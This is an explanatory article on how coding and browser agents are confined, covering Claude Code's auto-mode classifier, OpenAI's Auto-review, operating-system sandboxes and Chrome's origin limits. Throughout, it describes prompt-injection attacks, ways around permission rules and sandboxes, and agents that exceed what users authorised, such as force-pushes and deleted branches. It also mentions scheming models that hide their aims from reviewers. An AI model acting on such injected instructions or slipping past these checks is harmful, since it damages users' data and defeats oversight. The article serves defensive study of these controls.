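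The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that a branch belongs to the user. It leaves out the results because hostile text usually arrives in them, and a web page that misled the agent could also mislead the classifier. If a file tells the agent to post the user's passwords to some address, the classifier doesn't need to see the file, because it can see that the agent is trying to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned. When Anthropic tried showing the classifier everything, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions.

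This design withholds some useful information from the classifier. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. The design also lets in some untrusted text, because the classifier reads the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent, and a stranger's project can include one. To prevent a similar attack, Anthropic already ignores auto mode settings stored in the project folder, since a hostile project could use them to approve its own commands.

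### How many dangerous actions does auto mode miss?

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real attempts by an agent to do too much. But the classifier missed only about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project), and the classifier took this as consent to a force-push.

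In April 2026, an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a far higher rate. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The test used 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the limits were not, and the agent took 253 actions that changed something. According to BestHub's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the requests covered four routine tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old build files.

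| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions, Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out, Anthropic | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in front of testers, Anthropic | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions, Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81.0% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions that the classifier reviewed, Ji and colleagues | 91 | 70.3% |

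Part of the gap arises because Ji and colleagues counted every harmful change, including edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of all actions. The counts in BestHub's summary imply that auto mode missed 115 dangerous actions, including 51 unreviewed edits and 64 actions that the classifier reviewed and allowed. Auto mode did worst on tasks that involved clearing out old build files, where it missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. When the usual command wasn't available in these tasks, agents often edited the underlying records directly.

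The selection of cases also differs. Anthropic's 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set may leave out subtler mistakes that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues wrote requests to invite subtle mistakes, which are presumably a small part of ordinary work. They attribute the gap to this difference in workload and say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. The labeling differs too, since a Claude model labeled which actions in the stress test were dangerous and people checked its labels.

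In the stress test, however, the classifier blocked about 30% of the dangerous actions it reviewed and 32% of the harmless ones. It did not distinguish between them, probably because it lacked the necessary information. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete old branches, and neither the request nor the command shows that one belongs to a colleague, the classifier can't learn this by reading both more closely.

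Anthropic has since given the classifier more context. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information about that work, and it can check whether code is going to a public or a private project. Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, planted artificial attacks in recordings of real coding sessions. The share of attacks that the classifier missed then fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had never shown Anthropic some of those attacks, so the company could not have tuned the classifier to them.

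### What a command doesn't reveal

More context about the project doesn't solve the problem that a command can start other code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing the files left over from building a program. What it removes depends on a file in the project, so it deletes only the leftovers in one project but the source code and its whole history in another. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

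Wu and colleagues tested auto mode's rules and two-stage check in Claude Code, but used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so their results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's own model. On 682 tasks where the straightforward approach causes damage, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval. On 102 tasks where a script or program hid the damage, harm occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. The runs without approval used a different harness, which could account for some of these differences.

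A stricter reviewer didn't solve the problem. The researchers paired each of the 102 tasks with a harmless version that had the same request and command but a script that did no damage. A reviewer that saw the full conversation but not what the script did reduced harm to 17.6%. It also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in a container without a network connection, records what changed, and shows the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. With this evidence, harm fell to 7.8% and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. Caper can undo only what happens inside the container, so it would not help with a command that has to change a live service. The researchers also didn't test it against an attacker who knows about it, and hostile code could do nothing harmful during the trial run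 and cause damage later.

Willison describes an attack that exploits the same gap. A software package comes with instructions to download model files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals every file it can find. The command looks like ordinary setup and follows the package's instructions. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this, and concludes that agents should run without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

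### Review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's review model, Auto-review, has fewer requests to review because Codex starts in a sandbox. There, the agent can edit files in the workspace and run commands without approval, but it has no network access by default. When it needs something outside the sandbox, such as a web address or a file in another folder, it submits a request. According to *Auto-review*, part of OpenAI's Codex documentation, a separate agent, rather than the user, reviews the request. The reviewer sees a shortened record of the session and the exact action, and it can look things up but not change anything.

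If the reviewer approves, that one action runs. If it refuses, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can override a refusal, but the override covers only that exact action, which the reviewer checks again.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Auto-review therefore cut the prompts from 720 to 3, in line with OpenAI's estimate of a roughly 200-fold reduction. OpenAI warns that these proportions depend on the work and on how the user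 sets up the sandbox.

Auto-review accounts for this whole reduction, but it reviewed only 720 actions because the other 93% stayed inside the sandbox. A sandbox also reduces prompts without a review model. Anthropic says adding one to Claude Code cut prompts by 84%. The snapshot doesn't show whether any of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Auto-review approved 99% of the requests it saw, a slightly higher rate than that of Claude Code's users, so a high approval rate alone can't distinguish a good reviewer from an inattentive one.

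OpenAI used artificial cases to measure Auto-review's mistakes. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when the attacker wanted to run code or steal data, but 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional actions it missed were too minor to matter. They don't give the number of cases, so the precision of these percentages is unknown.

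Unlike auto mode's classifier, Auto-review receives the agent's tool results and its messages to the user, though not its hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but hostile text in the tool results can also reach it. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Auto-review also never reviews damage done inside the sandbox, where the agent can delete the whole workspace without making a request. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would never have reached it.

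Neither company claims its review model guarantees safety. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and in March it conceded that someone who carefully reads every prompt might be worse off using auto mode. OpenAI says Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox.

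### When a human prompt is still worth the interruption

Asking the user is most useful when the user knows something that neither the agent nor a review model can find out. The group that stress-tested auto mode later gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, with approval prompts switched off. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. They chose the wrong target mainly when the request didn't identify the right one, and hints that a mistake would affect other people hardly made them more hesitant. If a request doesn't make clear which branches it covers, for example, the agent could ask whether the user means those on the shared server or only those on their own machine. The user can answer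 at once, and the answer gives the agent the information it lacked. Asking the user to allow a long command provides no such information unless the user works out what the command does.

Prompts also make sense for rare actions that can't be undone. Chrome's pause before a purchase follows this reasoning, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The customers Vorwerck interviewed also review messages to other people. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set up auto mode so that it doesn't approve emails or chat messages, and an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks every comment that Claude writes on his colleagues' code. Anthropic chose these customers, so their accounts show how some satisfied users work but don't establish how much safer this makes them.

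Some users supervise agents without permission prompts. Anthropic reports that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This kind of supervision requires a person who is watching and understands the work well enough to notice when it goes wrong. The Nuro engineer once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and he could not have supervised it this way while he slept.

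Users can keep a prompt for particular actions in auto mode. A rule in Claude Code's settings can require approval for every command that begins with "git push", which sends changes to a shared server, and the rule applies before the classifier sees the command. But Anthropic warns that the rule matches only the start of the command, so the agent can bypass it, even by accident, by putting an option between "git" and "push". Anthropic suggests a script that inspects the whole command. Requiring a person's approval on the server before it accepts changes to important branches is safer still, because that limit applies however the agent writes the command.

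## How is a coding agent confined on a developer's machine?

The operating system on a developer's machine can enforce limits in the same way. Claude Code and Codex can both run shell commands in a process sandbox, where the operating system checks what each command actually does.

### From a proposed command to its result

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to get a JavaScript project running, and the model proposes "npm install && npm test", which downloads the packages the project depends on and then runs its tests. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains what happens if the developer has turned on the sandbox and chosen to let sandboxed commands run without asking for approval.

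1. The harness checks the command against the developer's permission rules. If no rule forbids it, the harness starts it inside the sandbox without asking.

2. npm tries to contact the registry, the public server that holds the packages. The sandbox starts with no approved addresses, so Claude Code asks the developer about this one. If they agree, the address joins the allowlist and later commands can use it too.

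3. npm writes the packages into the project folder, which the sandbox permits. Some packages include scripts that run during installation. npm starts these scripts as child processes, and the operating system applies the same limits to them and to anything they start in turn. If a script tries to add a line to the developer's shell startup file, the write fails.

4. The tests run under the same limits, and their output goes back to the model, including any errors.

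5. If the sandbox caused an error, the model may propose running the command again outside it. This retry goes through the usual permission checks and needs the developer's approval.

Approving the retry can give the command far more access than it needs. A test may have failed only because it couldn't write to a cache folder, but outside the sandbox it can write anywhere the developer can and contact any address. Anthropic therefore recommends allowing writes to that one folder in the sandbox's settings. An organisation can also turn off these retries.

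In Codex, where sandboxed commands have no network access by default, the installation would need approval from the user or from Auto-review.

### What commands can read and write

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the project folder but can read almost the whole computer, including the folders where developers usually keep private keys and cloud credentials. Codex can also read files almost anywhere, as OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

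Broad read access is convenient because development tools load libraries and settings from all over the disk. Developers who want a tighter limit can block particular folders. One of Anthropic's sample configurations blocks the home folder except for the project folder. Blocking folders doesn't protect credentials in environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit these variables by default, though another setting removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials.

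Claude Code and Codex both protect some files from changes, mainly because software outside the sandbox may later act on them. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to the agent's own settings files, so a command can't loosen its own limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes three folders in the workspace read-only: its own settings folder, another folder for agents, and .git, where the version control program Git keeps a project's history. Git has to write to .git to record a new version, so this protection can interfere with ordinary work. In a linked worktree, an extra working copy of a project, Claude Code allows writes to the shared .git folder but blocks changes to its configuration and its hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically.

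Neither sandbox stops a command from deleting the project itself. When Codex starts, it recommends letting the agent edit files if the folder is under version control, and read-only access if it isn't.

### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

On macOS, both agents use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system. Codex starts each command with a profile, a set of rules that matches the access the user has chosen, and macOS enforces it. Codex can write a different profile for the next command, so changing the limits is quick.

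On Linux, both agents use bubblewrap, a small program that gives a command its own view of the computer, in which most of the disk can be read-only, the project folder writable and the network absent. It does this with namespaces, a kernel feature that containers also use. Bubblewrap is lighter than an ordinary container because it doesn't need administrator rights or a separate set of system files.

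Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Codex uses it with bubblewrap. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Commands can sometimes use these sockets to get around file limits. For example, a command that can use the socket for Docker, a popular container program, can start a container with access to the host's files.

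Landlock, another Linux kernel feature, lets an ordinary program give up access to files and network ports before it runs untrusted code. The program can't regain that access later. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock with seccomp in a sandbox designed for agents. The kernel enforces the fixed rules, such as which folders a command may change. A supervising program makes decisions that depend on what a command does as it runs, such as which server it tries to contact.

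Wang and Zheng also point out that installing packages and running tests need different permissions. Installation needs network access, but the tests that follow usually don't. If one set of limits covers both, the tests keep access that only the installation needed. Sandlock can detect when the test program starts and withdraw network access then.

Startup time matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, and starting the same command in Docker took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. Python and several common development tools ran unmodified once the researchers gave them access to their temporary folders. Sandlock also passed all ten of the researchers' checks, such as blocking a forbidden write and allowing a permitted one. The checks covered only simple cases, so they don't show how well Sandlock would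 withstand a skilled attacker.

A developer usually wants to permit particular sites rather than the whole internet. Claude Code does this with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays network traffic. Sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through the proxy, which checks the name of the requested site against a list of permitted sites. The proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what a command sends to a permitted site.

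Codex has a similar proxy, but it is off by default. If a user turns on network access without the proxy, commands can contact any address. With the proxy on, Codex permits only listed sites and normally blocks addresses on the user's machine and local network.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. If the sandbox restricts only file writes, a malicious installation script can read a private key and send it to the attacker. If it restricts only the network, the script can add a command to the developer's shell startup file, and that command later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

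With its default settings, the sandbox protects secrets mainly by limiting network access. Anthropic said when it launched the sandbox that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal a user's private keys. But sandboxed commands can read those keys by default, so the claim is true only if the commands can't send the keys anywhere. The network limit may not be enough if the developer has approved a site that accepts uploads from strangers. If the developer also blocks access to the keys, an attacker has to get past both limits.

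### How OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows

Windows had no equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap that suited a coding agent. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let the agent run without restrictions. His team considered and rejected three existing Windows features.

AppContainer is the Windows sandbox for apps. It provides strong isolation and suits apps whose exact needs are known in advance. But a coding agent may use Git, Python, a package installer and whatever other programs it chooses as it works.

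Windows Sandbox starts a temporary virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop. It isolates programs well and runs most software, but the agent would work outside the developer's project and tools. OpenAI would have had to set up each new desktop and connect it to the developer's machine. Windows Sandbox also isn't available on Windows Home.

Windows integrity labels mark programs and files as more or less trusted, and Windows stops a less trusted program from changing a more trusted file. OpenAI could have given both Codex and the project folder a low label, but every other program on the machine with a low label could then have changed the project too.

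#### How write-restricted tokens work

The team therefore built its own sandbox from more basic parts. Windows identifies each user and group by a security identifier. Each file lists the identifiers with permission to read or change it, and each running program carries a token that shows whose permissions it has.

A write-restricted token makes Windows check every write twice. Windows allows the write only if both the user and at least one identifier on a separate list in the token have permission to change the file. OpenAI created an identifier called "sandbox-write", which belongs to no real person, and added it to this list in each sandboxed command's token. OpenAI gave the identifier permission to change the project folder, except for the protected folders inside it.

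When a sandboxed npm writes to the project folder, both the developer and sandbox-write have permission, so the write succeeds. When it tries to change a file in the developer's Documents folder, only the developer has permission, so Windows blocks the change. The developer's own programs have ordinary tokens, so they work as before.

The list in the token also includes Everyone, a standard Windows group. A folder that lets Everyone make changes therefore passes the second check, even if it is outside the project. OpenAI's *Windows* says that Codex warns users about such folders and advises them to correct the permissions.

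This design controlled file writes precisely, but it required changing file permissions on the developer's machine. Those changes could be slow in a large project and might have to be repeated if the sandbox's rules changed later.

#### Why the first network block was weak

OpenAI wanted the first version to work without administrator rights, so it couldn't use Windows Firewall. Instead, that version set environment variables that directed web traffic to a dead address on the same machine. It also placed fake versions of two remote-access programs, SSH and SCP, where Windows would find them before the real ones.

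These measures stopped many ordinary tools, but they relied on programs following the settings. A malicious program could ignore the settings and open its own connection, and so could a harmless one that used its own networking code. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory", and his team decided it was too weak.

Even with administrator rights, a firewall rule wouldn't have worked with this design. Windows Firewall can't select programs by an identifier like sandbox-write. The sandboxed commands still ran under the developer's account, so a rule for that account would have blocked the developer's other programs too. A rule for Python would have affected every use of Python, and a rule for Codex wouldn't have covered the programs it started.

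#### Separate accounts for sandboxed commands

The solution was to run the commands under different Windows accounts. During setup, which now needs administrator approval, Codex creates two accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from any program running under the offline account. Commands still have write-restricted tokens, so the limits on changing files remain.

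Codex runs as the developer, and Windows wouldn't reliably let it start a command with a restricted token for one of the new sandbox accounts. OpenAI therefore added a small program that starts under the sandbox account, creates the restricted token and runs the command.

The other problem was that Windows users can't normally read each other's personal folders, so many commands would have failed. OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read whatever the developer could, so the setup gives the new accounts read access to the developer's personal folder and several system folders. In doing so, OpenAI gave up the protection that separate accounts could have given the developer's private files.

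Some companies block account creation or firewall changes on employees' computers. On those computers, Codex falls back to the original sandbox, which has weaker network protection. OpenAI recommends this fallback only as a temporary solution.

#### Microsoft's later alternative

In June 2026, Microsoft previewed Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), its own tools for confining agents, in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). Developers specify which files and network addresses an agent can use, and the operating system enforces the limits. Microsoft said that GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in the terminal, had adopted MXC to restrict the code it generates and runs. According to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, Microsoft announced general availability on October 7, 2026.

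MXC's standard process sandbox on Windows uses AppContainer, which OpenAI had rejected. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) examined the preview's source code and found that its firewall rules apply to a single AppContainer. MXC can therefore restrict one sandbox's network access without creating a separate Windows account. Developers still have to work out which files each tool needs. To help them, one mode blocks and records forbidden actions, while another allows and records them, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*. These records may be incomplete if the agent later uses a tool it didn't use during the trial.

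MXC can also run an agent under a separate Windows account. Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft keeps this agent from seeing the user's personal folders unless someone shares them. This protects private files better but requires more setup.

Microsoft warned in the preview's documentation that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". The general release suggests that Microsoft now considers most of MXC ready for use, but it isn't evidence that the sandbox can resist a determined attacker. OpenAI has added MXC to Codex as an option on Windows and now calls its own two sandboxes legacy, according to Navigara, which lists changes to Codex's code.

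### Confining single commands or the whole agent

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. It doesn't cover local connectors, the agent's own tools for reading and editing files, or hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points. Anthropic therefore says this sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work.

The sandbox doesn't control how the model uses a command's output. If a sandboxed command prints a password, the network limit stops that command from sending it to an attacker. But the model now has the password in its context and could include it in a web request made with a tool outside the sandbox. The agent's permission rules may stop that request. The output also goes to the company running the model, whether or not the command is sandboxed.

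Developers can instead put all of Claude Code inside a container, a VM or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the whole agent, including its file tools, hooks and local connectors. Anthropic still describes the runtime as a beta research preview.

Confining the whole agent also has a drawback, because the sandbox must let the agent connect to the company that runs its model and may contain the agent's login. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with its command sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. Developers can reduce this risk by also putting a tighter sandbox around each command.

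The table compares the local defaults of Codex and Claude Code with what Microsoft and Holmwood report about Copilot CLI's use of MXC. The details for Codex on Linux come from OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

| | Codex | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot CLI with MXC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | Yes | No, the user has to turn it on | Microsoft's announcement doesn't say |
| Does it limit reading? | Very little | Very little | Yes, according to a policy that developers set |
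| What does it cover? | Commands, the programs they start and built-in file operations | Commands and the programs they start | Code that the agent generates and runs |
| What happens if it can't start? | On Windows, Codex uses a weaker sandbox. On Linux, it tries a built-in substitute for bubblewrap and warns the user if that fails. | Claude Code warns the user and runs commands without a sandbox | In the preview, MXC chose the strongest method available on the machine |

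Claude Code's response when its sandbox fails to start is the riskiest in the table, because a developer who overlooks the warning may think the sandbox is working. The usual permission rules still apply, but nothing limits a command once it starts. Organisations can set Claude Code to refuse to start instead. Sandlock refuses by default if the Linux kernel lacks the features it needs.

Codex always asks for approval when a connector marks a tool as destructive. This helps if connectors mark their tools accurately, but a malicious or badly written connector may leave a destructive tool unmarked.

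### Cloud coding containers

A coding agent can also run on the vendor's servers, where it has no access to the developer's laptop. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. During setup, the container can use the network to install packages and can access any secrets the developer has supplied. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which has no internet access unless the developer turns it on.

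In the npm example, setup would download the packages, and the agent would then edit the code and run the tests offline. A malicious instruction in the project's README could still lead the agent to damage the code, but the agent would have no stored secrets to steal and no direct way to send the code out. The separation protects less well against a malicious package, because the package's installation script would run during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available. Developers should supply only the secrets that installation needs.

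Removing credentials before the agent starts doesn't work if the agent needs them during the task. Claude Code's cloud version, which runs in a virtual machine, keeps the developer's GitHub token outside the machine and gives the agent's copy of Git a more limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent sends changes to GitHub, the proxy checks that they are going to the permitted branch and then adds the real token. Malicious code in the virtual machine can misuse the access the proxy permits, but it can't steal the token and use it elsewhere.

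Cloud containers protect the laptop best, but the agent can't use the developer's local tools and files. They suit projects that are already on GitHub and that the vendor's servers can build, but are less useful when a task needs a local database or a device connected to the developer's computer.

### Project settings that ran before the user agreed

A sandbox protects the user only from code that runs inside it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. Three of them let code run before the user had agreed to anything.

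In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review a proposed change. The project included a Claude Code settings file with a hook written by an attacker. When the developer started Claude Code in that folder, it read the settings and ran the attacker's command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. In the other two flaws, Claude Code also processed input from a folder before the user had trusted it.

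Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user to agree before it reads or runs a project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same machine as cautiously as a request from the internet.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox wouldn't have contained the hook, because hooks run outside it. A container or VM around the whole agent would have limited the damage. The fix also depends on the user's answer, since a developer who trusts the folder just to look at the code may still allow a malicious hook to run. It is safer to open an unfamiliar project in a container first, or to read its settings in an ordinary text editor before starting the agent.

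### Fewer prompts, but some tools stop working

Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer permission prompts dates from October 2025 and is based on its own staff's use of Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't say how many people or sessions the figure covers, or how it made the comparison. Developers with different projects and settings may see a smaller or larger reduction.

The figure measures interruptions, not safety. A sandbox also improves safety by limiting what unreviewed commands can do, but the developer still needs to answer the remaining prompts carefully. Many are requests to use a new site or leave the sandbox, where a mistake can do the most harm.

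The main cost is that some development tools don't work in the sandbox. Anthropic lists several examples for Claude Code:

- Jest, a program for testing JavaScript code, may freeze or fail unless the developer turns off the file-watching program it uses.
- Docker doesn't work in the sandbox at all.
- On macOS, some command-line tools can't verify secure connections. They include GitHub's tool, Google Cloud's tool and Terraform, which sets up servers and other infrastructure.
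- Ubuntu 24.04 and later versions may stop bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. The user then has to add a security profile that permits it.

Anthropic suggests letting Docker and the command-line tools run outside the sandbox. But Docker can give access to the host's files, and the Google Cloud tool and Terraform can delete live services. An exception for every Docker command could therefore undo much of the sandbox's protection, unless a permission rule or a review model checks those commands.

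OpenAI uses narrower exceptions for its own staff. OpenAI (2026) describes rules that let Codex run a few commands outside the sandbox without approval. One rule permits commands that view proposed changes on GitHub, and another permits commands that inspect the company's computing clusters. Neither rule covers commands that modify the proposed changes or the clusters. OpenAI also prevents its staff from turning the sandbox off.

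Companies that use Claude Code can require the sandbox too, but even when a company manages the settings, a developer can add to the list of commands that run outside it. A company that needs a firm boundary should therefore run the whole agent in a container or VM that the developer can't reconfigure.

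## How is a browser agent confined when the user is logged in?

Even a well-built container or VM does little to confine a browser agent that works in the user's own accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent in its Atlas browser, released that October, couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use other apps on the computer. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a test attack that needed none of those abilities. The attacker sent the user an email containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, it came across the email, followed the instructions and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive.

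A file sandbox would have blocked nothing, because no file on the computer changed and no unusual program ran. A network rule against the mail service would have blocked the user's task as well. Limits on a browser agent therefore mainly have to cover which sites it can read, where it can click and type, and which accounts are open in the browser it uses.

### How browsers keep sites apart

Browsers have always had to protect users from hostile pages, because anyone can publish one and the user may have their bank open in the next tab. The main protection is the same-origin policy. An origin is a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port, so a shop and a mail service have different origins. A script on the shop's page can't read the user's mail unless the mail service allows it. The script can make the browser send some kinds of request to the mail service, but it can't read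 the reply without that permission.

Site isolation is a second barrier in case the browser has a bug. Chrome runs pages from different sites in separate processes, and the operating system keeps each process out of the others' memory. If a malicious page takes over its process, the user's mail is still in a different process. A site is slightly broader than an origin here, since it includes all the addresses under one registered domain.

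Both protections restrict the code on web pages but not the user, who can read a message in one tab and retype it in another. A browser agent can do the same. Text from the user's mailbox and a shop's reviews ends up together in the model's context, and the agent can type into either site. A sentence in a review can therefore tell the agent to read the user's mail and copy it out, which a script in the review couldn't do itself. Parker says that an unrestricted agent under an attacker's control amounts to a way around site isolation. Keeping each agent on a single site would solve this but rule out many tasks people want done.

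### A shopping task in Chrome

Google launched Chrome's browser agent, auto browse, on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). The agent can use any site the user is signed in to. Parker's December 2025 post explains how Google planned to limit it. For example, suppose a user asks the agent to look up the ingredients for a lasagne on a recipe site and order them from a supermarket where the user has an account. The user is also signed in to their mail and their bank.

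Gemini, Google's model, first shows the user a plan to approve. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that Gemini chooses the sites and may share personal information with them, so reviewing the plan is a good time to check for unfamiliar shops.

In the full design, Chrome then keeps two lists of origins for the task. The agent can only read content from origins on the read-only list, but it can read, click and type on pages from origins on the read-writable list. The recipe site belongs on the read-only list and the supermarket on the read-writable one. The mail service and the bank are on neither list, even though the user is signed in to both.

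The agent can propose an origin, but a separate gating function, which never sees any web content, decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. A hostile comment under the lasagne recipe might lead the agent to propose opening the user's mail, but the comment can't influence the gating function, which would allow this only if it judged the mail site relevant to the recipe task.

The lists also let the agent send what it has read only to read-writable origins, so it couldn't post the user's home address as a comment on the recipe site. Chrome can enforce part of this limit by withholding content from the model. If the recipe page contains an advertisement in a frame (a page embedded within the page) from an unlisted origin, the model never receives the advertisement. The model does receive readers' comments if the recipe site serves them as part of its own page. A classifier scans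 each page for prompt injection as the agent works, and Chrome blocks actions based on content that the classifier flags. Parker doesn't claim the classifier catches everything.

When the agent proposes adding pasta to the cart, another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. Adding pasta fits the request, but the critic should veto a change to the account's delivery address, which doesn't. After a veto, the critic gives the agent feedback so that the agent can try something else. If vetoes continue, the agent can hand the task back to the user.

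The attacker therefore can't write to the critic directly, but may still be able to reach it through the agent, which has read the hostile comment and could repeat parts of it in the text it proposes to type. Parker says only that the critic sees "metadata" about the action, so it isn't clear how much of that text the critic would see.

If the supermarket has run out of ricotta, the agent may try another shop. A version of the critic checks that the new origin is relevant before Chrome opens it. It makes the same check if a page tries to send the browser to a new origin.

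Chrome also has to check the full web address, because a hijacked agent could leak text from the user's supermarket account by adding it to the address of a page on the attacker's server. Chrome prevents this with a fixed rule that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones, which shouldn't include any address containing the user's private text.

Some of Chrome's confirmations are more dependable than others. Before the agent visits a bank or a site with personal medical information, Chrome checks the address against a list of sensitive sites and asks the user to confirm if it finds a match. This check works the same way every time, at least for sites on the list. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker says that the agent "will try to pause", but it first has to recognise that a click is consequential.

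According to Google's help page, Gemini may ask the user to personally complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It is also meant to ask before submitting forms, changing the user's data or scheduling events. These steps are common, so users could develop the same approval fatigue seen with coding agents. Google warns that Gemini might still buy something without permission, and holds the user responsible if it does.

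### How much of this design has Google shipped?

Parker said in December 2025 that Google's first version tracked only the read-writable list. Without a read-only list, the agent can presumably click and type on any site it needs to read. In the lasagne task, a hijacked agent could then post the user's address or past orders as a comment on the recipe site.

Google's later statements don't make clear whether it has added the read-only list. In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was adjusting the protections based on real use and had built more collections of attacks to test them. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) said that Chrome limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, but didn't distinguish between reading and writing.

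The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is based, gives a more detailed but still incomplete picture. In a June 2026 copy, checks on moves between origins and prompts before sensitive sites are on by default. But the setting that makes Chrome confirm each move to a new origin is off, and another setting allows the agent's tool requests to add new origins implicitly. Comments in the code also describe a trial mode in which the browser checks with Google's server whether a move is acceptable but records the answer without acting on it.

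If these defaults applied to everyone, the origin limits would be much weaker than in Parker's design. But Google can change such settings for users without changing the code, so the defaults don't show which settings people's browsers use. Still, they suggest that users shouldn't assume the full design is in place.

Google pays researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries. This means that Google treats the boundaries as security limits and expects to repair them, though it doesn't show that they hold. Businesses can also pay for a version of Chrome that inspects what the agent transfers and applies their own rules on sensitive data, according to Berschadski. If those rules detect a customer list, they could stop the agent from sending it even to a permitted site.

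### Keeping web pages out of the planning

According to Parker, the dual-LLM (large language model) pattern and CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind research, partly inspired the critic. Both are stricter than Chrome because they use different models to read web pages and choose actions, whereas in Chrome the model that chooses the actions also reads the pages.

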